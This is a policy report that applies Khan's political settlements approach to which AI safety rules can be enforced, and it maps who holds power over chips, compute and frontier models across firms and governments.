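# Which AI safety rules can be enforced, given who holds power over compute and models

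## What makes a rule enforceable?

AI safety rules are requirements meant to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that train them. Some require a company to test a model before releasing it, or to report accidents afterwards. Others govern compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, for instance by requiring a licence to export advanced chips. Governments write many of these rules into law, and companies adopt others as voluntary promises.

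Most countries have speed limits, fishing quotas and bans on bribery, but obedience to them ranges from near-universal to nominal. Development economists who take the political settlements approach first ask how hard, and for how long, the people hurt by a rule can fight it, whereas poor compliance is usually blamed on the enforcer for having too few inspectors, slow courts or small fines. In their view, a rule binds only if the people it hurts cannot resist it more easily than others can enforce it.

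The approach grew out of work on land rights, industrial subsidies and corruption, mostly in Asia and Africa. No published study appears to apply it fully to AI, so this report's arguments about AI companies and their suppliers are inferences from the approach, and the economists who developed it may disagree with them.

### Power and the cost of enforcement

The fullest statement comes from Mushtaq Khan's *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (2010). Khan, an economist at SOAS University of London, asked why the same institution works in one country and fails in another. Industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen industries, brought excellent results in some developing countries and very poor ones in others. The prevailing theory, new institutional economics, treats institutions as rules that lower the cost of finding a partner, agreeing a contract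 and checking that the other side keeps to it. Khan objects that every rule also distributes gains and losses, and that the losers react.

He defines a political settlement as a combination of power and institutions that fit each other and can last. They fit when the institutions give powerful groups a share of benefits in line with their power. A group that gets less will push to change the rules until it succeeds or gives up. To last, the combination must also keep the economy running and keep conflict below the level at which the settlement would break down.

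Power here means holding power, the ability of a group to engage in a conflict and survive it. Khan takes the idea from the game of chicken, in which both sides lose if they collide and whoever holds out longer wins. Holding power depends on a group's ability to harm others and to withstand the harm others do to it. Money helps with both, but not always. Poor groups can often bear more pain than rich ones, and a rich organisation may have commitments, such as large debts and impatient investors, that make a long fight intolerable. The size of a group, its organisation and its reputation for being in the right also count, which is why the richer side sometimes loses.

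Khan grants that an agency's staff, budget and skill matter, but he adds that its success depends on the resistance it meets and the support it can find. Opponents of a rule can challenge it in court, quietly ignore it, withdraw their investments, strike or, in some countries, take up arms. Each of these makes the rule harder to enforce, so the same rule can be easy to enforce against one group and extremely hard to enforce against another.

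Paying the losers to accept a rule may fail in practice, even when the rule benefits society enough to cover the payments. Khan calls the argument for such payments "arithmetically valid but practically naive". The losers may not believe that the payments will continue, and the payments weaken the incentives of the people who have to fund them. If many groups believe they deserve a share, their claims can add up to more than the rule is worth.

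Tim Kelsall, a development researcher, defines a political settlement differently in *Towards a universal political settlement concept* (2018), as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict and gives each an acceptable share. He also objects to stretching the term to cover power within a single area of policy, such as health care, where the contestants could never threaten the country's peace. Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replied that parties can sign an agreement and then cheat, so a theory that begins with the agreement doesn't explain the hard part, which is why they would keep it. Kelsall's objection to stretching the term is fair, since a contest over AI rules takes place within a settlement and is hardly one itself. But Khan's argument is stronger on enforcement, because a rule that powerful parties have promised to follow still needs some reason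 for them to follow it.

### The fishing lake

Khan's clearest example is an imagined lake that anyone may fish. If everybody takes as much as they can, the fish stock collapses. To prevent this, somebody needs the authority to limit the catch and a reason to use that authority. One solution gives one person ownership of the lake, including the right to decide who fishes and to keep the surplus. Another gives the fishermen joint ownership.

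A new institutional economist would compare private and collective ownership by how much work each takes to run. A single owner can decide quickly and only has to watch outsiders, while a collective has to reach agreement and then stop its own members from breaking it. By that measure, private ownership looks like the better rule.

Now suppose the fishermen have about equal power, perhaps because they own similar boats or belong to equally strong local networks. Private ownership gives nearly all the gain to one of them, and the rest have both the motive and the means to fight it. They keep fishing or challenge the owner in other ways, legal and illegal, so the owner cannot enforce the property right. Collective ownership would be slower and clumsier, but most of the fishermen would gain something from it, and the reduction in conflict could easily outweigh the extra meetings.

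The answer reverses if one fisherman is far stronger than the others. His neighbours then gain little by contesting his title, and any contest ends quickly, so private ownership takes little effort to enforce and may well be the more efficient rule.

Khan does not judge whether either arrangement is just. Making a rule fairer does not make it easier to enforce unless the people who benefit from it have the power to defend it. This is a problem for people who design safety rules, because such rules usually benefit a scattered public and disadvantage a few organised firms.

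### Partial enforcement and the price of insisting

When resistance to a rule is strong, governments seldom repeal it or enforce it in full. More often, they keep the rule on the books and enforce it only as far as powerful groups tolerate, which Khan calls partial enforcement. Sometimes the authorities cannot stop the violations. Sometimes the people who benefit from the rule share the proceeds to avoid conflict. For example, a landowner may pay a local strongman to protect a title that the police will not, so the title looks secure but is worth less to the landowner.

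Enforcement can go beyond this point, but it reduces political stability. Khan plots the trade-off as a curve, with economic growth on the horizontal axis and political stability on the vertical one. Fuller enforcement of a growth-promoting rule moves the country to the right, and resistance moves it down. The curve falls more steeply when the groups that stand to lose are stronger. A horizontal line marks the least stability that the ruling coalition can survive, and enforcement has to stop where the curve meets it. Crossing the line may only mean a lost election, but in the worst cases the political settlement itself breaks up.

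Khan's curve only ranks degrees of stability, because strikes, lost votes and violence have no common unit, but it is still useful for comparing strategies. A government that confronts the losers meets strong opposition at first, but if they give up, the whole curve shifts in its favour and the next step meets less. A government that buys them off with a share of the benefits, or a role in running the scheme, starts smoothly but may face more opposition later. In Khan's example, powerful patrons help to allocate an industrial subsidy. New factories open on schedule, but years later the same patrons obstruct officials who try to withdraw support from the firms that never became competitive. Khan also expects reforms introduced one at a time to meet less resistance than a package, which gives separate opponents a reason to unite.

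The same reasoning applies to goals other than growth. If the horizontal axis measures how much the risk of disaster falls, the curve describes the choice facing a government that wants to restrain its AI companies. The vertical axis then measures the harm those companies and their allies can inflict on the government, such as by cancelling investment or campaigning against it in an election.

### When does breaking a rule pay?

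Economists have a standard condition for deterrence. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

*g* > *p* × *F*.

According to Khan and Roy (2022), in *Making anti-corruption real*, most campaigns against corruption use transparency measures to catch more offenders and accountability measures to punish them harder. Khan and Roy report that such measures have done poorly across much of the developing world, and they trace the failure to a hidden assumption that somebody has the power and the will to punish detected offences.

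Khan and Roy's argument is easier to follow if the chance of punishment, *p*, is split into *d* × *s*, where *d* is the chance of detection and *s* is the chance that punishment follows detection. (The notation is not theirs.) Under what they call a rule of law, *s* is high and the same for everybody. Elsewhere, *s* depends on who the offender is and whom the offence has hurt. A powerful offender can also bargain down the penalty, *F*.

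In an invented example, a fisherman can earn 100 by exceeding his quota. The fine is 500, the warden detects half of all breaches, and four in five detected breaches lead to a fine. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 500 = 200, so he keeps to the quota. His better-connected neighbour faces the same law and warden, but only one in five of his detected breaches leads to a fine, and he can settle for half the amount. His expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 250 = 25, so he overfishes. Doubling the fine or detecting every breach would raise that to 50. Doing both would raise it to 100, which only equals his gain from overfishing.

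Resistance also takes lawyers and favours, and a complete account would add these to the expected penalty. For an organisation that already employs the lawyers, the addition may be small. A later discussion of fines and lawsuits considers whether real fines come close to AI companies' gains. Khan warns against calculating the expected penalty from the figures in the statute.

In Bangladesh, about half of the doctors posted to rural clinics may be absent at any time, so the authorities installed fingerprint monitors and published the attendance records online. Detection became almost perfect, but Khan and Roy report that officials took no effective action because there were too many offenders to punish.

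They draw a second lesson from the same clinics. In a survey experiment, researchers divided doctors into those who already attended, those who stayed away for defensible reasons, such as a lack of security for women, and those who would not attend under any conditions. As long as many people break a rule because they cannot reasonably follow it, the true free-riders can hide among them and have allies against enforcement. A safety rule that no AI developer knew how to satisfy would probably have the same weakness, since careful firms would break it too and join careless ones in opposing enforcement.

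### Peer enforcement

If a regulator is weaker than the firms it regulates, others must supply the power to enforce its rules, and often these are other firms. Peer enforcement is pressure to obey from organisations that have the power and the interest to apply it. Khan and Roy call this pressure horizontal, in contrast to the vertical pressure an authority applies to those it supervises.

A queue is the simplest case. People wait their turn because others would object if they didn't, and the police rarely need to step in. This works in a bank in the capital, where the customers have similar standing. In a poor district of the same country, where a few people have power over the rest, nobody stops one of them from pushing in. A policeman who tries may be reprimanded at the station for upsetting an important local.

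Firms can go beyond disapproval by refusing to trade with an offender, warning others, or pressing the authorities to act. Khan and Roy argue that rich countries owe much of their rule of law to dense networks of such pressure, which operate so constantly that people stop noticing them. An official there can punish a company far more powerful than she is because other organisations will back her, and will turn against her if she ignores the offence. *What is ACE?*, the introduction to SOAS ACE, the anti-corruption consortium that Khan and Roy lead, estimates that enforcement across a whole society takes thousands of powerful organisations.

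The best evidence comes from cases in which the formal rules were the same but the surrounding organisations differed. In Bangladesh, researchers compared 12 training providers with similar courses, the same supervising agency and the same reporting rules. Each earned part of its income by placing trainees in jobs, which gave it a reason to invent placements. The share of false reports ranged from zero to 60 per cent. Providers that served well-run factories were honest, because those factories wanted skilled workers and noticed at once when training was poor. Providers that served badly run factories had no such check, because those factories were content with cheap unskilled labour.

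A larger comparison covered 58 private power plants that sold electricity to the Bangladeshi state over eight years. After adjusting for fuel, size and year of construction, the researchers found a 25 per cent price difference, with the cheaper contracts coming from projects that had low-cost public development finance, open to any investor. The procurement law had not changed, but the finance drew in bidders without political connections. Well-connected firms still won sometimes, but they had to bid much lower. Twelve providers and 58 plants are small samples, and the researchers were testing their own theory, so some unmeasured difference may account for part of the pattern. Even so, these comparisons are more persuasive than the country histories that much of the approach relies on, because the formal enforcer is the same within each one.

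In a guide for policymakers, *A New Approach to Anti-Corruption*, Roy, Khan and Slota (2022) advise that peers who enforce a rule should be at least as powerful as the violators and must also want the rule to hold. A secure monopoly may have enough power but no interest in enforcement. Where there are few productive firms, Khan and Roy expect them to be tempted to collude with the government for favours and leave one another alone. Shutt (2025), in *Political corruption and enforcement*, finds that peer enforcement has not been tried on political corruption, where fewer people have the power or interest to apply pressure and demanding enforcement is riskier. Peer enforcement therefore seems difficult in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. The case of the training providers suggests an alternative, since the pressure on them came from demanding customers, not rival providers.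 In AI, similar pressure might come from the firms that supply, insure or buy from the developers.

### Four outcomes for a rule

Resistance can leave a rule in one of four conditions, which the lake again makes concrete.

| Outcome | What happens | On the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Those whom the rule hurts obey it, or pay a penalty that makes them stop | Every boat keeps to its quota |
| Partly enforced | The rule stands, and officials apply it only as far as powerful groups tolerate | The warden fines small boats and ignores the large ones |
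| Evaded | The rule stands, and its targets break or sidestep it | Boats fish at night, or land their catch where nobody counts it |
| Captured | The rule or the regulator comes to serve the industry, or part of it, through that industry's influence | The largest owner drafts a quota that keeps newcomers off the water |

Khan uses partial enforcement more broadly, to cover violations of every kind as well as cases in which powerful groups take a share of the benefits. The narrower sense is useful because different enforcement failures need different remedies. Extra inspectors can uncover a breach that a company hides, but they don't help when the inspector already knows about a breach and is afraid to punish it. Capture, which has a large literature, is even harder to spot because companies may fully obey a captured rule.

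A rule can also become harder or easier to enforce over time. Lax enforcement encourages evasion, while an industry that has adapted to a rule may start to find it useful.

### Objections to the approach

Khan built his framework for developing countries, and he held that in rich countries formal rules largely match the distribution of power. The most powerful people there own productive businesses, and their incomes come from property rights and contracts that the state already protects. Because the law serves their interests, it is easy to enforce, and Khan concedes that a separate study of power can seem superfluous. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so his framework may explain little about them, and a well-drafted statute enforced by a competent agency may be enough.

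But the coincidence Khan describes is strongest for rules that protect owners. He says that in rich countries, fights over distribution stay within limits that the owners of productive property find acceptable, and he expects owners to resist levies that single out particular firms. A rule that stops a few named companies from selling their newest product resembles such a levy much more than a general tax. Khan and Roy add that selective enforcement occurs in every country, though it is far more widespread in poorer ones.

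The objection is still partly right. A regulator in a rich country can call on courts and police that no company would physically resist, and companies rarely defy a final court order openly. They probably contest rules earlier and less visibly, by trying to influence the drafting of the law, the agency's budget, the appeal and the size of the settlement. In such countries, partial enforcement and regulatory capture should be more common than outright refusal.

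Another worry is that the reasoning becomes circular when an analyst infers power from the same contest that power is supposed to explain. The analyst says that a rule failed because its opponents were powerful, then cites the failure as proof of their power. Anyone can explain any outcome this way. Khan also calls power and institutions "circular and interdependent", but he means a harmless feedback loop in the world, in which power shapes the rules, the rules generate income, and the income sustains power. He deals with this loop by taking the distribution of power as given whenever he examines a single rule.

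Khan's defence starts from the historical record. Earlier conflicts and the contestants' visible organisation show who could hold out against whom before the contest begins. He admits that this is only a rough guide, because determination and strategy are hard to observe. He thinks many conflicts happen for this reason, since the weaker side would concede without a fight if everyone could see who would win.

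Measurement remains the weak point of research on political settlements. Behuria, Buur and Gray (2017) noted in *Studying political settlements in Africa* that researchers used the concept of holding power in different ways, and so studied it by different methods. Kelsall and vom Hau (2020), in *Beyond Institutions*, still saw little progress on measuring settlements. A 2022 book by Kelsall and five co-authors offers tools for coding settlements and applies them to 42 countries. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester presented the book as a response to such problems, but codes for whole countries are of limited help with one industry.

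The Bangladeshi comparisons suggest a more practical method. The researchers could describe a factory's production line, or the terms of a power plant's finance, without knowing how much fraud or overpricing they would find. Using this method for AI means first establishing who can withhold what from whom, who could replace what they lost, and how long each side could last without the other, and only then looking at which rules have held.

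## Who holds power over chips, data centres and models?

An AI model depends on a long supply chain, and a few firms dominate most of its stages. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make chips designed by other firms, above all Nvidia. Three companies supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Cloud providers buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them to AI companies, which use them to train models.

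Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can control AI more easily through computing hardware than through data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and several stages of the chip supply chain have only one or a few suppliers. A refusal to supply at one of these stages stops everyone who depends on it. But market share alone is a poor guide to who holds power, because a monopolist may need a government's permission to trade, or may lose more from a refusal than its customer does.

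The comparison below infers each actor's holding power from its market position, finances and legal powers.

| Actor | What it controls | Costs it can impose | Costs it can absorb | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | The only machines able to print the most advanced chips | Withholding machines, parts and servicing | High, because buyers are queuing, though losing China would hurt | TSMC, its largest customer; American and German suppliers; Dutch and US export rules |
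| TSMC | Manufacture of almost every leading AI chip | Halting most new AI chips | High, for the same reason | ASML, memory makers, American chip designers, Taiwan and the US |
| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | Delaying or rationing chip production | High while the shortage lasts | Chip designers, equipment makers, export rules |
| Nvidia | The design of most AI chips in use | Delaying or refusing deliveries | High against small buyers, lower against the largest | TSMC, memory makers, four or five big customers, US export licences |
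| Cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle) | Most of the world's AI compute; Google and Amazon also design chips | Cutting off an AI company's computing at once | High, since most have other large businesses | TSMC, Nvidia, and AI companies as tenants |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Leading models and the staff who build them | Withdrawing models, moving investment, withholding information | Low if they lose compute | Cloud providers, investors, the US government |
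| US federal government | Export licences and a claim over foreign goods made with US technology | Blocking sales of chips, machines or model access | High in a short dispute, lower if AI investment suffers | American companies for its lead in AI; allies for chipmaking |
| China | Its own AI companies, a large market and supplies of older chips | Blocking exports and punishing foreign firms | High at home, low if it loses foreign chip technology | Foreign memory, chips and machines |
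| European Union | Access to its market | Fines and bans on sale | Low if it loses access to foreign models | American models and compute |
| Netherlands and Taiwan | Legal authority over ASML and TSMC | Refusing export licences | Low | American technology, markets and security ties |

### Machines, factories and memory

Every leading-edge chip needs an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, and only ASML makes them. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported third-quarter sales of about €11.7 billion and a warning that supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company's quarterly profit had risen from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year, and that it had already planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. While demand exceeds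 supply, ASML can drop a customer and sell the same machine to another.

ASML keeps some control over its EUV machines after selling them. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in July 2026, reports that the company says it knows the location of all 340 it has produced, monitors them online and is the only firm able to transport them. But ASML is vulnerable because it depends on China for revenue. EUV machines are barred from going there, but sales of older deep ultraviolet machines, with their parts and services, brought in about a third of ASML's 2025 revenue.

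TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 58.7 per cent, as 郑 reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68 per cent of that revenue. TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion over the year. In talks with Terafab, a chipmaking project that Tesla and SpaceX started, TSMC was open to several forms of cooperation but insisted on running any shared factory itself, which gives some idea of its bargaining position.

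Memory was the tightest bottleneck in 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. By the end of that year, this memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the main American chip designers spent on components, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. All three makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

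The memory shortage matters more than the number of suppliers. If memory makers had spare capacity, a buyer refused by one could go to the other two. AI chip designers could get more leading-edge processor capacity by outbidding phone makers, since AI chips used only about 11 per cent of that output in 2024 and 2025. They could not get more high-bandwidth memory this way, because almost nobody else buys it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. It concluded that this had given the US government leverage, because new factories take years to build.

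A supplier that can sell everything it makes could refuse to supply a careless AI company and lose little revenue. It therefore has the power that peer enforcement requires, but it probably has no interest in using it. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers have no obvious commercial reason to care whether a developer tests its models properly, and they would seldom know, because they are three or four steps up the supply chain from the model.

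### Nvidia and the customers that compete with it

Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Stanford HAI attributes much of the rest to chips from Google and Amazon. A smaller AI company or cloud provider that lost access to Nvidia's chips would struggle to replace them. The largest buyers are in a stronger position. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, an average of around a tenth each.

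Some of these customers also compete with Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American firm Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Google can therefore withstand a dispute with Nvidia better than Microsoft or Oracle could.

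Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's does not end the dependence on TSMC. All three companies' chips need its advanced packaging, a process that joins the processor to its memory, and together with AMD they take 80–85 per cent of TSMC's capacity for it. More competition among designers therefore weakens Nvidia but leaves the chokepoints further up the supply chain in place. A rule that relied on TSMC's cooperation would keep its force as Google's TPUs spread, while one that relied on Nvidia's would lose some of it.

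### Who owns the compute, and who uses it?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 per cent, less than that of any of the four largest American owners.

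Counting by country gives a similar picture. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is higher here than in the count by company, partly because this count follows chips to a country through customs and production records, while the other assigns them to the companies that bought them and leaves out smuggled chips. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share below 5 per cent. These numbers are rough. Epoch AI works from company accounts and analysts' estimates, and it compares chips by peak speed, which can misstate how much useful work they do.

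The companies that train the best-known models use a surprisingly small share of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total that Google's holdings imply. The rest runs recommendation systems, other companies' products and smaller models.

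OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI's main suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud provider, CoreWeave, while Anthropic's were Amazon and Google. If its main suppliers cut it off, either company would lose its products as well as its research, because it uses the same chips to train models and to serve users. Switching providers would be difficult in a shortage. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and few providers could take on a customer of that size at short notice.

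The cost of entry also protects the owners. Global capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted a public alternative to the private clouds would have to compete with their owners for the same scarce chips.

### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

Cloud providers could cut off the AI developers that use their data centres, but they have a financial reason not to. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment.

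Cloud providers also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own business customers and split the proceeds with the two companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes two versions. Anthropic counts all the money from these sales as revenue, pays for the computing and gives the cloud provider a further share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the money as revenue and did not pay for the computing. In such arrangements, the AI company may have no operational control over the chips that run its model.

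Google's position is the most complicated. It supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services, owns part of it, and competes with it through its Gemini models. If a safety rule held Anthropic back, Google might gain as a competitor but would lose as a supplier and investor. Outsiders cannot easily tell which interest would matter more to Google, so a regulator would be unwise to count on it either to enforce the rule or to side with Anthropic.

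Other companies have integrated the stages. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories probably rely mostly on compute that their parent companies own, and xAI owned most of its compute before SpaceX bought it. No outside landlord can shut these developers down by withdrawing compute. But Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave, outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres, and lenders sometimes hold a company's chips as security for its debts. SpaceX has also begun renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google, so developers may switch between buying compute from a rival and selling it to them.

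These ties seem to both help and hinder enforcement. They give cloud providers detailed knowledge of their tenants and a reason to prevent a disaster that would wipe out their investment, but also a reason to keep quiet about smaller breaches. Khan and Roy expect firms in a small, closely connected group to leave one another alone, and the cloud providers and AI companies fit that description better than the many independent factories in their Bangladeshi example.

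### What governments can do

In the United States, the executive branch has the fastest and most far-reaching powers. It decides which advanced chips may leave the country. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it can also restrict goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology or software. It can act against models too, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced ones. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that under the Trump administration the federal government has sought influence over the whole industry, from energy supply to technical standards.

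However, a new president can easily revoke a predecessor's executive orders. President Biden issued a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. Companies that expect a reversal have reason to negotiate or to delay complying until the next election.

Congress can make lasting rules, but it acts slowly. CERRE notes that it had passed no major AI statute by mid-2026. What Congress refuses to pass can still matter. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped the states from regulating AI. The administration then turned to an executive order, a weaker instrument than a statute, which set out a policy of challenging state AI laws.

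US states have no say over chip exports, but some can regulate companies on their own territory. A state that hosts the industry can regulate it most directly, but also has the most investment to lose. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, and New York has adopted a similar law. Both states met resistance. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 out of concern for innovation, and New York brought its text closer to California's. Colorado went further than either with a law on high-risk AI systems. After pressure from industry and the federal government, it first delayed the law and then, in May 2026, removed the duties to manage risks and assess impacts.

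The European Union controls access to a large market. Its AI Act lets it regulate foreign developers that want to sell there, and its competition laws can limit how far the largest firms extend their dominance. It has no comparable power over supply, because Europe produces few frontier models and owns little compute. A ban on an American product would therefore also hurt the European firms that use it. The power to control exports might give the EU something to bargain with, but that power remains with its member states.

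China's government has more authority over its own AI companies than any Western government has over its own. CERRE describes Chinese firms as instruments of state policy that may compete where competition speeds up development, but only with as much independence as the government allows. China can also retaliate abroad. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked the company's exports from Chinese territory, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. China has also introduced rules that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American export controls.

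China's weakness is advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Epoch also finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. China's government may be able to bear such a shock for longer than these figures suggest because it can direct its companies, but this would not replace the missing chips.

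### Small states with a chokepoint

In theory, the Netherlands could block the production of advanced chips that depend on new EUV machines by refusing to license ASML's exports. In practice it has much less freedom, as Casteels (2026) explains in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe. The light source in every EUV machine comes from San Diego, and other critical parts come from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The Dutch government did withhold a licence for EUV exports to China in 2019 and added restrictions in 2023, but it acted under American pressure both times.

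The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban the sale of many older ASML machines to Chinese chipmakers and the servicing of those they already have. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to machines with even a single American component, which includes nearly everything ASML builds.

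The Dutch have responded with persuasion. In November 2026 the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they were supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Neither the statement nor the letter threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

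Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, are more hopeful, arguing that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels accepts the reasoning but replies that the dependence is unequal, because the Netherlands could not easily replace American markets and components. He is probably right about a prolonged conflict. But the bill's 150-day period suggests that its sponsors would prefer allied consent, so allied governments can ask for something in return, such as exceptions or more time.

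Taiwan's position resembles the Dutch one, but with higher stakes. Taiwan could leave most of the world short of new AI chips by halting TSMC's work, but this would wreck its largest company and alienate the United States, which it relies on for arms. Its power lies in the damage other countries would suffer if Taiwan were harmed. It would keep most of that power under TSMC's plans to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad in the next few years.

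### Stopping an activity and shaping it

The suppliers furthest from the model are the hardest to replace, but their refusal to supply takes the longest to affect AI developers. They can shape a developer's work over time but can't stop it quickly. A cloud provider can stop that work within hours by closing the developer's account. If TSMC refused to make new chips, the developer could keep using the ones it had. If ASML refused to deliver new machines, TSMC's factories would keep running, and the loss might take years to reach AI companies. This is presumably why the MATCH Act covers servicing as well as sales, since machines eventually break down without maintenance.

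The faster world AI compute grows, the sooner a company that can't buy more chips falls behind. According to Stanford HAI, the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company that kept its chips but could buy no more would have about 30 per cent of its original share after one year and 9 per cent after two. It could still run its existing models, but it would struggle to train competitive ones. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for sales of new chips since 2024, the company would keep 40 per cent of its original share after one year and 16 per cent after two.

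Companies make most of the many small decisions that shape AI development. Cloud providers decide where to build data centres and how to divide scarce chips between their own laboratories and their customers. AI companies decide how to train a model and what to disclose about it. Governments can influence these choices with subsidies, competition law and reporting duties, but they depend on the companies for much of the information they need.

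The distinction matters because many safety rules require shaping, not just refusal. A ban on selling a chip to a particular buyer only needs someone to refuse the sale, but a duty to test a model thoroughly needs someone who can recognise a thorough test. Although ASML and TSMC have great power to stop chip production, that does not help them judge a safety report. Their threat to refuse supply could support a testing rule only if somebody else judged the tests.

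Using the power to cut off supply can also weaken it, as when restrictions on exporting EUV machines gave China a reason to develop its own. Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. The Economist found that most experts thought this unrealistic and expected a fully functional machine to take perhaps a decade, though they conceded that China was moving faster than they had expected. Control over EUV machines that lasts ten years may be enough to enforce an urgent safety rule, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent one.

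### Do companies or states dominate?

Some political scientists believe that the largest technology companies now rival states. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reviews this literature, including Ian Bremmer's description of technology firms as geopolitical actors and Vili Lehdonvirta's comparison of online platforms to autocratic rulers. The companies own infrastructure that governments need, know more about the technology than their regulators, spend heavily on lobbying, and can threaten to move if rules become too strict. Some have market values larger than the annual output of many small countries, but that comparison proves little because market value reflects all expected future profits rather than one year's production.

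The opposing view rests on the state's control over law and territory. Data centres need land, electricity and chips, and governments can withhold all three. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, an older study of American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, predicted that the state would become more able and more inclined to control AI, with export controls among its tools. That part of the forecast has held up well. The study also predicted that legislation would increasingly constrain AI companies, which has happened in some American states and in Europe but hardly at all in Congress.

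Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship between governments and companies as zero-sum. A government may subsidise a company while restricting its exports. The company may resist one law and still sell surveillance tools or weapons to the agency that enforces another. This describes the American case well. It also explains why a government might leave a power unused, because it wants the companies to obey but also to beat their Chinese rivals.

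CERRE, a think tank, says that a few large companies are easier to watch than many small ones, but that they also bargain with the state on more equal terms and have a better chance of capturing it. It believes that private power in AI is more contested than policymakers assume, and that cheaper models may disperse it. Epoch AI's figures give some reason to doubt this, at least for compute, because the five largest owners' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years. Amazon and Microsoft supported CERRE's project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

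The balance of power between governments and AI companies varies by country. Singapore, where technology produced 17.7 per cent of national output in 2024, has little leverage over a foreign AI company and would lose much if one left. The Chinese government can overrule any company on its territory. The US government can also overrule its companies, and a threat to relocate carries little weight because US export rules still apply to chips abroad. It had Anthropic suspend foreign access to its best models for nearly three weeks. But even the US government, the strongest of the three, negotiated terms with the company before lifting the restrictions.

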